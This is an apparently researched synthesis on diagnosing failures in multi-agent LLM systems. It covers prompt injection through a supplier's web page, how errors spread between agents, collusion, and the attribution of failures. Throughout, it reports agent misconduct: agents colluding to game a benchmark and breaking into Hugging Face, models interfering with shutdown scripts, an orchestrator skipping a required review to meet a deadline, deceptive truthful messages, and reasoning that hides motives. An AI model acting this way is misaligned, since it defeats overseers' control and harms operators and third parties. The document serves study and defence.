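The problem of a program using its legitimate authority for someone else's purpose predates language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Its compiler, a program that translates users' code, had permission to write files in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user gave the name of Tymshare's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

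Hardy writes that the compiler "serves two masters". It had one authority from the user and another from the company, but could not specify which one it was using. If it could have specified the user's authority when opening the billing file, the system would have refused.

Tymshare first tried a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy's remedy is a capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The user has to provide a token for the output file, and a user without access to the billing file has no token for that file.

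The payer resembles the compiler, since its authority to spend money comes from the company while the choice of recipient depends on the supplier's page. The equivalent fix would be a payment tool that accepts only a token for one particular account, issued after vetting. The tool would then reject an account number planted in a web page. The token helps only if the decision to issue it depends on something the page can't influence, such as the company's own list of cleared suppliers. In the pump example, the planted sentence led the orchestrator to treat the firm as already vetted, so an orchestrator that could issue tokens would have issued one.

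The analogy is imperfect because a language model can notice that a supplier is vouching for itself, whereas Hardy explains that the compiler could not have caught the problem by checking file names, since users sometimes had good reasons to write to that directory. The model may notice only some of the time, though, and the payer in the pump example can't notice at all because it doesn't see the claim.

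### How much the chain contributes

An attack that succeeds against several agents might also have succeeded against one. Yang and colleagues propose testing this by removing the interaction between agents and seeing whether the effect stays, shrinks or disappears. For the pump order, the operator could give all four jobs to a single agent with the same tools and the same web page, then compare how often it makes the wrong payment with the original system's rate of, say, 40 in 100 runs.

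| Case | What the comparison shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited | The effect stays about the same | The single agent makes the wrong payment in 39 runs |
| Amplified | The effect is still possible but smaller | The single agent makes the wrong payment in 10 runs |
| Composition-induced | The effect disappears | Two harmless-looking fragments become an instruction only when an agent combines them |
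| Structurally multi-agent | Removing the interaction also removes the thing under test | Hostile agents corrupt a vote |

An amplified effect need not be more frequent. Interaction can also help it reach more agents, last longer or do more damage.

In the composition-induced case, the investigator tests each fragment separately and then both together. If neither does anything alone, the combination caused the failure.

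A corrupted vote can't be studied by comparing the group with a single agent, because a single agent has no vote to corrupt. If three of seven voting agents are hostile, classical guarantees for group decisions no longer apply, because they require fewer than a third of the members to be faulty. To study a corrupted vote or collusion, the investigator has to keep the group and change how its members are connected, for instance by closing the channel between two of the hostile agents.

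If the effect is inherited, the operator has to make the agent that reads web pages harder to fool, and rearranging the team will achieve little. If the chain amplifies the effect, the operator has to improve the handovers between agents. An inherited effect can still meet all four criteria for unintended propagation, because they depend on whether an agent relayed the text, not on whether relaying it made things worse.

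However, replacing four agents with one changes several things at once. The single agent can see where the claim came from, but it also has every tool and more to read. Yang and colleagues advise changing one feature at a time where possible. In the pump system, the operator could keep all four agents and attach the original web page to the payer's order. If wrong payments then became rarer, the missing source was probably part of the cause.

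Few researchers make such comparisons. Yang and colleagues examined 44 works that evaluate the security of multi-agent systems. Of the 21 that tested attacks with a single-agent equivalent, only six ran the single agent. Of the 36 that tested effects without one, 12 varied the relation in question. (Some works did both kinds of test.)

*Comprehensive Vulnerability Analysis is Necessary for Trustworthy LLM-MAS* (2025) describes attacks on a banking system in which one agent plans and another executes. Injected content succeeded about 90% of the time, whether it entered with the planner's input or in the executor's output. The paper concludes that the weakness comes from interactions in the system and not from individual agents. The two success rates don't establish this without a comparison to a single agent with the same tools, which might be just as easy to fool.

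### Telling injected content from honest error

An agent's own mistake can travel down a delegation chain the same way a planted sentence does. As in the pump example, the operator can tell the two apart by finding where the claim first appears in the trace.

Agents rephrase claims, so *From Spark to Fire* tracks reliance on a claim instead of only searching for its exact words. An agent has adopted a claim if its output implies the claim, or if its conclusion would fail without the claim. In the pump example, the payment order depends on clearance without mentioning it, so the orchestrator has adopted the claim.

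The paper also separates false claims from claims that the agent's evidence doesn't support, and the two kinds of failure often differ in this respect. A researcher agent that invents a register check makes an unsupported claim, while one that repeats the planted sentence gives an accurate summary of a page that is wrong. An auditor who compares each summary with its source would therefore catch the invented check but miss the injected content.

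An outdated web page is harder to classify. Nobody planted it to mislead, but it comes from outside the system and agents may accept it as fact. I would treat it as injected content, since the operator would fix both problems the same way.

### How far a single error spreads

*From Spark to Fire* models the spread of a false claim roughly as epidemiologists model an infection. In each round, every agent that already holds the claim has a chance β of passing it to each agent that reads its messages. With *k* such sources,

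probability of adopting the claim = 1 − (1 − β)ᵏ

For teams in which every agent talks to every other, the researchers estimated β at 0.37. One source therefore convinces an agent 37% of the time, and three sources 1 − 0.63³ = 75% of the time. The three may all be repeating the same original mistake. Estimates of δ, the probability that an agent drops the claim in a given round, were between 0 and 0.025, so agents rarely dropped it.

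A small error grows at first if β × ρ > δ, where ρ measures how densely the agents are connected. For five agents that all read each other, ρ is 4, so β × ρ is 0.37 × 4 = 1.48, far above the δ of 0.025. In a chain where messages only travel forwards, ρ is 0 and the formula predicts no growth, although the error can still travel from the first agent to the last. The formula only covers errors that grow through repetition, but an error can cause harm by passing through a delegation chain once.

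To test how honest errors spread, the researchers planted an outdated notice about a data source in the first agent's instructions in each of six frameworks. In five, every agent ended up relying on the notice, even though some of the teams included a reviewer.

I doubt that ordinary mistakes spread this well. The notice was in the agent's system-level instructions, which it has good reason to believe. In a separate experiment, the researchers inserted false claims through ordinary messages. A bare claim reached the final result in fewer than 12% of runs in every reported combination of framework and task except one, where the rate was 46.7%. When the researchers made the claim look officially approved, it succeeded in 85–100% of runs in five of the six frameworks. A claim's apparent authority mattered far more than its content, which is also why the planted sentence becomes more dangerous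 each time an agent forwards it.

Mazumder and colleagues found less contagion. They gave one agent in each team a false statement and counted how many later responses endorsed or relied on it. The share ranged from 17.7% with GPT 4.1 mini to 40.3% with Llama 3.1 8B. In further tests with the Llama model, falsehoods spread further when they were more plausible. These figures are shares of responses, while the 100% for the five frameworks is a share of agents at the end of a run, so the difference in measures may explain part of the gap.

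*From Spark to Fire* proposes a defence that doesn't depend on knowing whether an error was deliberate. Software between the agents splits each message into separate claims and records the source of each one and what depends on it. A claim counts as trusted only if it follows from confirmed claims or passes an outside check. The software blocks claims that contradict the confirmed ones and can forward uncertain ones with a warning. According to the paper, this kept the error out of the final result in at least 89% of runs.

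The record of sources is also useful afterwards, because deleting the planted sentence doesn't remove its effects. Yang and colleagues note that influence can survive in memories, files and permissions after its source is removed. In the pump example, the company has now paid the supplier once, so the next order would count as a repeat purchase. The operator has to find and correct the record of that payment too.

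### Agents with orders to trust each other

Sometimes an agent accepts a claim because its instructions tell it to. Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-FIRE*, added 15 kinds of fault to three multi-agent systems. For one fault, "blind trust", they told an agent to accept another's output unconditionally and then put errors into that output. They scored each system by the share of tasks it still solved out of those it had solved without the fault.

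MetaGPT, which passes work down a line of agents, scored 0.0%. In Table-Critic, which answers questions about tables, one agent normally produces an answer, a judge checks it, and wrong answers go back for correction. When the judge was instructed to trust the answering agent, the system scored 6.32% with GPT-5 and 70.61% with DeepSeek-V3, the weaker model.

Jia and colleagues explain that GPT-5 obeyed the order and let the errors through, while DeepSeek-V3 often disobeyed it and challenged suspicious answers. This gives some experimental support to the concern that a more obedient agent may also be easier to fool. But choosing a model for its disobedience would be a mistake, because the same model might ignore a rule that requires approval.

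The ranking reversed under another fault, in which the researchers replaced correct facts with plausible false ones, invented reasoning steps or removed words such as "likely". MetaGPT then scored 45.34% with GPT-5, the stronger model, and 23.29% with DeepSeek-V3. MetaGPT's agents share a pool of messages, and GPT-5 could compare what it received with the original task. Under the earlier fault, where GPT-5 did worse, it had been instructed not to check.

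These experiments don't measure how much agents trust each other by default, because the researchers wrote the trust into the prompt. The faults they tested also came from inside the system, not from an outsider's text. But an operator may write a milder instruction to trust without realizing it, for example by telling a payment agent to rely on the orchestrator's decisions. If injected content then reaches the payment agent through the orchestrator, that instruction is one of the things to change.

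### How the layout changes the outcome

How far a false claim spreads can depend more on which agent first accepts it than on the claim itself. *From Spark to Fire* compares errors that start with the orchestrator, the agent that manages the others, with errors that start with a worker. In both frameworks tested, an error that started with the orchestrator reached every agent, but one that started with a worker reached only 9.7% of agents in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI. Agents that browse the web are usually workers, so injected content often has to get past the orchestrator before it can spread. The orchestrator is therefore a good place for a check, because if it accepts one agent's unsupported summary as fact, the error can reach the whole team.

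*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2025) also found that a hierarchy was the most resilient layout to honest errors. When the researchers added mistakes to agents' responses, performance fell by 5.5% in a layout where one agent directs two others that talk to each other, and by 10.5% and 23.7% in two other layouts. Letting agents challenge each other and adding an inspector recovered up to 96.4% of the errors.

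Mazumder and colleagues found more mixed results. The layout explained between 7% and 40% of the variation in how far their identifiers travelled, depending on the model, but it had a statistically significant effect on the spread of false beliefs in only one of the four models. They compared different tasks, each designed for its own layout. *From Spark to Fire* tested position more directly by moving an error around within one layout.

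*Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 designs using the same harmful requests. The table shows how often GPT-4o completed the harmful task in five of the designs.

| Design | Web browsing | Writing code | Using a desktop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 10.0% | 9.4% | 4.5% |
| Orchestrator and one worker, one step at a time | 3.0% | 25.0% | 2.3% |
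| Orchestrator and two specialists | 38.0% | 25.6% | 4.5% |
| Orchestrator and three specialists | 27.0% | 23.8% | 6.8% |
| Orchestrator and four specialists | 31.0% | 17.5% | 9.1% |

In web browsing, the single agent refused 75% of the requests at the planning stage, and the team with two specialists refused 40%. An agent told only to fill in one field is unlikely to recognise the purpose of the whole task. This counts as an amplified effect under Yang and colleagues' test, because the single agent also completed some of the harmful tasks. An operator who tested only harmless browsing tasks would have missed the effect, because the team with two specialists did slightly better on them than the single agent (95.2% against 92.9%). The desktop tests included only 44 harmful tasks, so the difference between 4.5% and 9.1% is two tasks.

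No layout was safest everywhere. Among teams of specialists, the one with a central orchestrator completed the largest share of harmful browsing tasks (31%), followed by a chain (16%) and a team in which all agents talk to each other (7%). In coding, the chain completed the largest share of harmful tasks (42.5%). The choice of model mattered at least as much as the layout. GPT-5.4 completed no harmful coding tasks in any design and at most 3% of the harmful browsing tasks.

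The harmful requests in this study came from the user, who normally has the authority to instruct the system, so the first criterion for unintended propagation isn't met. The results do show how dividing up a task can hide its purpose from the agents that carry it out, a problem the payer also has. They don't show how often agents lose track of a text's origin, and a layout that resists malicious users may still be vulnerable to malicious web pages.

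*TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) includes injected content. The researchers built teams of four agents for education, law, finance, healthcare and news, and ran them with ten models in three layouts: an orchestrator assigns the work, the agents take turns in a fixed order, or each agent decides who goes next. Each task needs at least two agents. The researchers conclude that the teams are highly vulnerable to attack.

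Only 50 of the 300 attack cases place the malicious text in material that the agents read while working. The others alter the user's request or corrupt the agents' own instructions. An overall score from such a test is therefore a poor measure of unintended propagation, and an operator choosing a layout to limit it should look at those 50 cases separately.

### An agent that knows the text is foreign

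The third criterion is hard to apply when an agent recognises that an instruction came from outside and follows it anyway. Suppose the orchestrator had seen the supplier's page itself, written in its reasoning that the clearance claim came from the supplier's own website, and then filed the order as a repeat purchase.

The agent may have believed that suppliers are allowed to certify themselves. In that case, it knew where the claim came from but was wrong about the claim's authority. It treated the claim as legitimate, so this is unintended propagation.

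But the orchestrator may know that the company doesn't accept such claims and use this one anyway, because skipping the review gets the pumps to the factory by Friday. That is an opportunistic violation, which the planted sentence made possible. An investigator should also record the sentence, since its author got what they wanted and may try again.

To tell these apart, the operator can rerun the case with a clear statement that suppliers can't certify themselves. If the orchestrator now sends the order for review, it had probably misunderstood or lost track of the rule. If it still skips the review, the payment tool will have to enforce the rule, because the orchestrator already had the text's origin and better labels on outside text won't help.

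### A bad idea from a colleague

Agents can also lead each other into mistakes without any outsider involved. Suppose the researcher agent suggests that "existing supplier" could cover any firm the company has ever emailed. The orchestrator adopts this definition and stops sending such firms for review.

The researcher is a member of the system and came up with the idea itself, so this case is not unintended propagation. It looks a lot like injected content because the researcher has no authority to change the rule. But if the case were classified as unintended propagation, the operator would search web pages and incoming files for a text that doesn't exist.

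The right category depends on why the orchestrator accepted the suggestion. If it sincerely believed the suggestion was the correct reading of the rule, a misunderstanding spread from one agent to another. If it knew the reading was wrong and used it as an excuse, it committed an opportunistic violation. If the two agents then coordinated to avoid reviews, they colluded.

Mazumder and colleagues tested this kind of influence by giving an agent a firm rule and messages from fellow agents that treated breaking the rule as normal. The agent broke it in 0.9% of its turns with Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B and 10.1% with Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers arranged the pressure, so these rates don't measure how often agents produce such ideas themselves.

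An operator can delete the researcher's suggestion and run the order again. If the orchestrator then follows the rule, the suggestion was decisive, though the result doesn't show whether the orchestrator was misled or used the suggestion as an excuse. To fix the problem, the operator could keep the definition of "existing supplier" in a file that no agent can edit and have the payment tool apply it. The researcher could still suggest a looser reading, but the payment tool would no longer release money on that basis.

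## How reliably a category can be read from the record

Most investigations start with a bad result and a log, before anything is rerun. The evidence in a typical record ranges from the outcome, which is of almost no use for judging intent, to the agents' written reasoning, where they sometimes state a motive outright.

### What the log can show

In the pump example, four different histories end in the same $48,000 payment, so the payment alone can't distinguish them. A bad outcome can also make an ordinary error look like the cause. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied groups of language models that debate a question over several rounds. Using a prompt that hid the result, they labelled errors in 500 debates that ended in the right answer and found at least one error in 91.2% of them. Reasoning errors appeared in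 35% of successful debates and the same share of failed ones. The failed groups differed mainly in not recovering. For example, agents stuck to a wrong framing of the question in 60% of failed debates and 8% of successful ones. An investigator who finds a reasoning error in a failed run therefore can't assume it caused the failure. It helps if labellers read the trace before they learn how the run ended.

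Actions are better evidence. A tool log can establish that the payer paid without approval, or that the researcher never opened the company register. It is much weaker evidence of why. The tool call is the same whether the payer forgot the rule, misread it or put the deadline first. A pattern over many orders helps a little. If the payer skips the review only on urgent orders, the deadline probably influences it, unless urgent orders also have the longest histories, in which the rule is most likely to have dropped out of the payer's context.

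Messages are the natural place to look for collusion and deception because they can contain an agreement or a false claim. But agents may discuss a scheme that they never carry out, as Colosseum's experiments showed, and they can mislead using only true statements. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Werewolf, a party game in which the villagers try to vote out hidden wolves. One wolf truthfully accuses the other. The villagers vote out the accused wolf and then trust the accuser, who continues to work against them. An auditor who checked only whether each message was accurate would miss this deception.

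Written reasoning is the only part of a trace where an agent might state its motive directly, as the payer did when it mentioned the Friday deadline, but it often leaves out what influenced the model. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning included the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%. If an agent's reasoning doesn't include a motive, that is weak evidence that it had none.

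A motive that does appear in the reasoning deserves more weight, but the agent may still not act on it. In the traces Cemri and colleagues labelled, the agents' second most common failure was acting against their own reasoning. Reasoning is still worth keeping because it can reveal things an agent's final report leaves out, as it did with the models that cheated in Ozer and Nti's coding tests.

### Running the case again with one thing changed

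Rerunning a test can distinguish between motives that would produce the same log. Some of the clearest evidence comes from a dispute over whether language models resist shutdown. In 2025, Palisade Research, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reported that some models had interfered with a shutdown script while working through maths problems. The models could have been trying to preserve themselves or to finish the problems, as they had been instructed to do. Nobody had told them whether that instruction took priority over shutdown.

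In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Google DeepMind researchers Rajamanoharan and Nanda investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro interfered with a shutdown. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was trying to complete what it took to be its main task. When the researchers stated in the prompt that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the assigned problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped interfering, and so did OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini.

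If these models had acted mainly to keep themselves running, the clarification should have made little difference, since the shutdown would have ended them either way. Conflicting instructions explain the result much better, and an operator could fix that conflict with one sentence. The result is weaker evidence against a mild preference for staying on, because a model with that preference might still obey a clear order. It also may not hold for other models and prompts. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Palisade reported that several models, including Grok 4, sometimes interfered with shutdown even when explicitly instructed not to.

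What an investigator should change in a rerun depends on the suspected category. They can replace an agent's partner to test for collusion, or remove the interaction between agents to see what a delegation chain contributes. One rerun is rarely enough, because agents behave differently from run to run. Suppose the payer skips the review in 40% of runs and the operator clarifies the rule. Even if the clarification did nothing, the next run would have a 60% chance of going well, but ten good runs in a row would have only a 0.6% chance (0.6¹⁰). For a failure that occurs in 2% of runs, the operator would need about 150 good runs in a row before the chance of seeing that many without a real improvement fell below 5%.

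The rerun also has to reproduce the original situation, including the length of the model's context. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models' refusal rates can shift by 30–70% once their context exceeds 100,000 tokens (a token is a short piece of text). A payer that broke a rule at the end of a long day might follow it in a short test, and the operator could wrongly attribute the difference to something else that had changed.

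Models may also notice that they are in a test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use well above chance, though not as well as people could. An agent that behaves well because it has recognised a test gets the same result as one whose problem the operator has fixed. A test that resumes from a saved point in the real run, with copies of the real files, gives the agent fewer clues than one that uses an invented order from a firm called "Test Supplier".

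When the record doesn't show why a model skipped a review, a good score on one safety benchmark is poor evidence that the model made an honest mistake. Li, Fung and colleagues tested twelve models on four safety benchmarks and found no sign that the benchmarks ranked them consistently. Agreement between the rankings was 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### How well labellers agree

Whatever the evidence, two people reading the same trace might label it differently. Researchers often measure their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance.

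Suppose two auditors read the same 100 traces and mark those in which an agent skipped a required check. Each marks ten traces, six of which the other also marks.

| | Second auditor marks it | Second auditor doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **First auditor marks it** | 6 | 4 |
| **First auditor doesn't** | 4 | 86 |

They agree on 6 + 86 = 92 traces. But if each had marked ten traces at random, they would still have agreed on 82% on average, mostly by both leaving a trace unmarked (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82). Kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that they achieved:

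kappa = (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.56

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Here, 92% agreement turns out to be fairly modest.

The human annotators behind MAST, Cemri and colleagues' taxonomy, reached a kappa of 0.88 after three rounds in which they labelled five traces, discussed every disagreement and rewrote the definitions. The figure therefore measures agreement among people who had helped write the definitions they were applying. In a later round, on systems and tasks not used to develop the taxonomy, kappa was 0.79, which is still high.

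Their judge model, OpenAI's o1, matched the human labels with 94% accuracy and a kappa of 0.77. The accuracy is high partly because most failure modes are absent from most traces. The published figures imply that only about 15% of the possible labels were positive, so a judge that never found any failure would have been about 85% accurate. o1 missed 23% of the failure modes that people had marked, and 17% of those it reported were wrong. Without labelled examples in its prompt, its kappa fell to 0.58.

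All of these figures concern failures that a reader can observe, such as repeating a step or stopping too early. Two annotators may agree that the payer skipped the review but disagree about whether it knew the rule. So the kappa of 0.88 for MAST's labels doesn't show that annotators could label intent as consistently.

No published study appears to have measured agreement on an agent's intent as a separate question. The nearest is Xu and colleagues' comparison of experts with their deception auditor, but it combined the false claim and the motive in one label. With modest resources, experimenters could give some agents a hidden aim and leave others to make honest mistakes, then ask people to label what each agent did and what it was trying to do. Because the experimenters would know the assigned aims, they could check whether the labellers were right as well as whether they agreed.

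*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) coded 1,331 AI incidents involving children and measured agreement between coders on 150 of them. Agreement was acceptable on the type of harm but only moderate on how the system had failed, where it fell below 0.80, the conventional threshold for reliable coding. The paper therefore treats findings based on the failure codes as provisional. According to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), better definitions and examples can reduce the variation between annotators but not remove it. If coders find it harder to agree on how a system failed than on the type of harm, they will probably find it harder still to agree on intent.

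### Several labels for one run

Labellers sometimes disagree because they have to choose one label for a run that deserves several. Pitre and colleagues, who built their taxonomy from 3,211 failed debates, allowed each debate as many labels as the evidence supported, mainly because a failed debate often has more than one cause. It may begin with misused evidence, continue with a dissenting agent that argues too weakly, and end with the group agreeing too early.

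They also found that the same behaviour can cause different failures depending on the context. A group that keeps changing its answer may be failing to reach consensus, because the majority never becomes stable. If an agent had already supplied the correct answer and the group then moved away from it, the failure is one of not preserving a correction. An annotator therefore has to tie each label to specific evidence in the trace.

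Three annotators labelled 200 of the failed debates. Pitre and colleagues measured the annotators' agreement with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of labels that two people both used by the number that either of them used. If one auditor labels a run "collusion" and "misleading report" and another labels it only "collusion", they share one label out of two and score 0.5. The annotators scored 0.82 on six broad categories and 0.73 on finer labels. These scores aren't directly comparable with kappa, because the Jaccard index doesn't correct for agreement by chance.

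Incident taggers had similar results on a much smaller sample. In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), three people tagged five AI security incidents with an average agreement of 0.71, while ChatGPT's agreement with the human coders was around 0.55.

### Finding the agent and the step

An investigator has to find the action that led to the failure before asking why the agent took it. Researchers call this first step failure attribution. According to a May 2026 survey by Qi and colleagues, the field began by asking a language model to read the whole log, and has since moved to training specialised models, tracing how information flowed between agents, and replaying the run to test suspected causes.

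Who&When, a common test, contains 184 failed runs. For each run, experts marked the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed, and the agent that took that step. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) reports the following accuracies for runs from a team that people designed and from teams that software assembled.

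| Method | Agent, designed team | Step, designed team | Agent, assembled teams | Step, assembled teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12.0% | 4.2% | 29.1% | 19.1% |
| One model reads the whole log | 48.3% | 5.2% | 59.5% | 15.9% |
| Liao and colleagues' method | 74.1% | 32.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |

The method works backwards from the final error to find which earlier information it depended on. It also looks for loops in which agents repeat an action without making progress. It then selects up to four suspicious steps and uses a language model to estimate which repair would have prevented the failure, without rerunning the task to check. The method still found the right step more often than any other in the comparison. Three other methods were slightly better at identifying the responsible agent in the assembled teams, and the best of them was correct 68.8% of the time.

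An operator who relied on the best of these methods would therefore look at the wrong step at least half the time. Liao and colleagues' best results used GPT-4o, an old model, but newer models also perform poorly. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) tested six judge models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and concluded that none of them could reliably locate failures. In software engineering, DeepSeek V4 Pro named the exact step in 17.9% of runs and Qwen 3.5 in 19.1%. The judges made their largest errors on the longest runs, where an operator most needs help.

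Attributing failures is difficult partly because experts don't always agree on which agent or step was responsible. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three annotators working independently reached a Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement similar to kappa that handles more than two labellers, of 0.72 for the responsible agent and 0.64 for the step. They then discussed the uncertain cases until everyone agreed. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) kept the disagreements instead. Of the steps that at least one annotator marked as causing a failure, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by only one. When a judge model picks a different step from the official answer, its choice may match that of a minority of the experts.

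Researchers can avoid this problem by creating the failures themselves. *ReCast* (2026) describes a newer collection, Who&When Pro, which contains 12,326 failures with known causes. To build it, researchers inserted one error into each successful run and kept only the runs that then failed. But the inserted errors can leave traces. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) examined a part of the collection in which the agent's written reasoning always stopped after the inserted error. Choosing the last step with any reasoning found the error 99.7% of the time. A judge could therefore score almost perfectly there without understanding what had gone wrong, by relying on a marker that real failures rarely have.

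Even a correct attribution doesn't show which category a failure belongs to. In the pump case with the planted sentence, the earliest step whose correction would have saved the order is the researcher's summary, and the researcher was honest. In the case with the bargain, that step is the blank file, which points to the researcher but not to the reviewer that had agreed to pass it. Qi and colleagues criticise most methods for assuming that each failure has one cause. They also warn that researchers may confuse where a failure becomes visible, what triggered it and which agent should bear responsibility.

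Liao and colleagues' method settles close cases partly by rules for dividing responsibility, for example between the agent that wrote a plan and the one that carried it out. These rules may be sensible, but another operator could choose different ones. Operators can use these tools most safely to get a short list of steps to test. Qi and colleagues describe one system, DoVer, that works this way and treats each suspected step as unproven until someone changes it and replays the run.

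### What a trace must contain

Many traces don't contain enough information to support any label. Li, Wang and colleagues argue that current multi-agent systems cannot link a claim to its evidence, the agent's intermediate beliefs, the change that produced the claim, and the cause of that change. They propose storing each belief as a separate entry. They use "belief" to mean a commitment that guides later actions, without claiming that the model has beliefs as people do.

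Each entry records how strongly the agent holds the belief, how uncertain it is, the supporting evidence, the reliability of the source, and how vulnerable the belief is to manipulation. When several agents agree, the system also checks whether their sources are independent, whether evidence supports the shared view, whether the agents may have coordinated, and whether the agreement extends beyond one cluster of agents.

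In the pump example, an entry for "the supplier has clearance" would name the supplier's own website as its only source. The orchestrator could then see what the researcher's summary had left out. Such entries could also help establish deception, much as a private list of the researcher's completed checks would.

But a language model writes these entries, so they may be no more faithful than its written reasoning. Li, Wang and colleagues tested a prototype only as a filter. On 1,013 cases designed to tempt a model into deception, it cut the share of unsafe results from 67.92% to 8.19%, as scored by a judge model. This is promising for prevention, but it doesn't show that auditors would label failures more accurately with these records. Li, Wang and colleagues also acknowledge a privacy risk, because a record of how easily someone's beliefs shift could help others manipulate that person. An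 operator who only wants to classify failures could leave that field out.

The software running an agent can save the exact text in the agent's context at each decision. This is one of the most useful records, and it doesn't require the agent to describe itself. It matters most for rule violations, because the software may have dropped the rule while summarising a long context. Without this record, an investigator knows that the agent once received the rule but not whether the rule was still in the context when the agent acted.

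The table applies these ideas to the four categories. The list of requirements is part of this synthesis.

| Category | What the trace must contain |
|---|---|
| Collusion | Every channel between the agents, including private ones and earlier runs; what each agent stood to gain; the system's assigned objective; how each agent treated other partners |
| Opportunistic violation | The rule and a snapshot showing it in the agent's context; the permitted alternatives at that moment, such as whether the reviewer was online; any reward or deadline |
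| Misleading representation of evidence | The original tool results next to the report; what the reader saw and relied on; for deception, any notes or plans that the agent wrote before the report |
| Unintended propagation | The outside text as it first arrived, with its source; what each agent received and passed on; the authority on which the last agent acted |

For all four, the operator also needs the model versions, prompts, settings and files needed for a rerun. How long the operator keeps records also matters. The researcher and reviewer made their bargain two days before the pump order, so a company that stored a separate log for each order would find no sign of the bargain in the pump order's log.

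Outsiders usually see much less of the record. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that public incident databases hold only what someone has reported publicly or volunteered, which is rarely enough to establish causes. Developers can collect far more about their own systems but have little incentive to share some of what they find. Mandatory reporting may help, and the EU's AI Act already requires the providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents. Without access to the trace, outside investigators can often say what an agent did but should usually record its intent as unresolved.

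## Cases that fit several categories: agent incidents of 2025 and 2026

Three incidents from 2025 and 2026 each fit several categories. Agents from OpenAI broke into another company's servers, agents in a British government test pressured a programmer to accept malicious code, and a hacking group used Anthropic's Claude for espionage. Each category depends on a different kind of fact, so an investigator can check each kind separately and apply every label the facts support.

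### Four questions for a mixed case

The sequence in this table is part of this synthesis, and its labels follow the working definitions.

| Question | Where to look | Label it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Where did the decisive aim or instruction come from? | The first place it appears: a prompt, an outside text, another agent's message or the agent's own reasoning | Unintended propagation, if agents relayed it from outside without sharing its author's aim |
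| Did the acting agent have the rule in its context? | The agent's instructions and what it wrote about them | Opportunistic violation, if it could also have complied |
| Did another party come to hold a false belief, and was that the purpose? | What the reader saw and did, and what the agent wrote beforehand | Misleading representation, or deception if the false belief was the purpose |
| Did each agent's conduct depend on the others'? | Messages, timing, and acts that could only help someone else | Collusion, if the agents shared an aim that conflicts with the objective or the rules |

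The first question is where the aim came from, because the answer determines whose conduct the other questions cover. If a person outside the system supplied the aim, the investigator has to ask both what that person knew and wanted and what the agents did. Two of the later questions are similar to ones in published guidance. According to The Decoder, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, wants investigators of such incidents to find out whether an agent took active steps to deceive people and whether instances of a model colluded.

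Each label needs its own confidence rating. High confidence means that messages, logs or reruns support the label directly and no other explanation fits as well. Medium means that the evidence favours the label but leaves a serious alternative, and low means that another explanation fits better. High confidence in one label doesn't rule out another, because an agent may clearly have broken a rule and possibly also have deceived someone. A case with many agents may also need different labels for different agents.

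### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software with ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must exploit a known flaw in a target program to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other.

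OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but they shared an internal server that supplied software packages. One agent, stuck on an impossible task, noticed that it could create folders there and asked for help in a folder's name. Others found the message and replied. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through the server, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Nearly all of the attackers ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. They reached the internet, found exposed login credentials and gained deep access to Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July.

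Within hours of the first message, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could produce the right flag for any task. They did not submit these flags because they had read the benchmark's paper and believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. OpenAI ran no such check, and METR concludes that the agents could have scored perfectly just by submitting the flags. The agents instead looked for ways to swap the target programs, forge their transcripts or tamper with the grading, and this search led to the attack on Hugging Face.

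| Label and confidence | Evidence for | Evidence against | What the label alone would hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collusion: high | Agents gave each other assignments and obeyed each other's vetoes | Nearly all ran on one model, so they might have acted alike without coordinating | Some agents were looking for ways to cheat before they met |
| Opportunistic violation: high, for agents acting alone | The instructions allowed only the specified flaw | Some agents may have seen no permitted way to report an impossible task | The agents made discoveries together that a lone agent probably couldn't have made |
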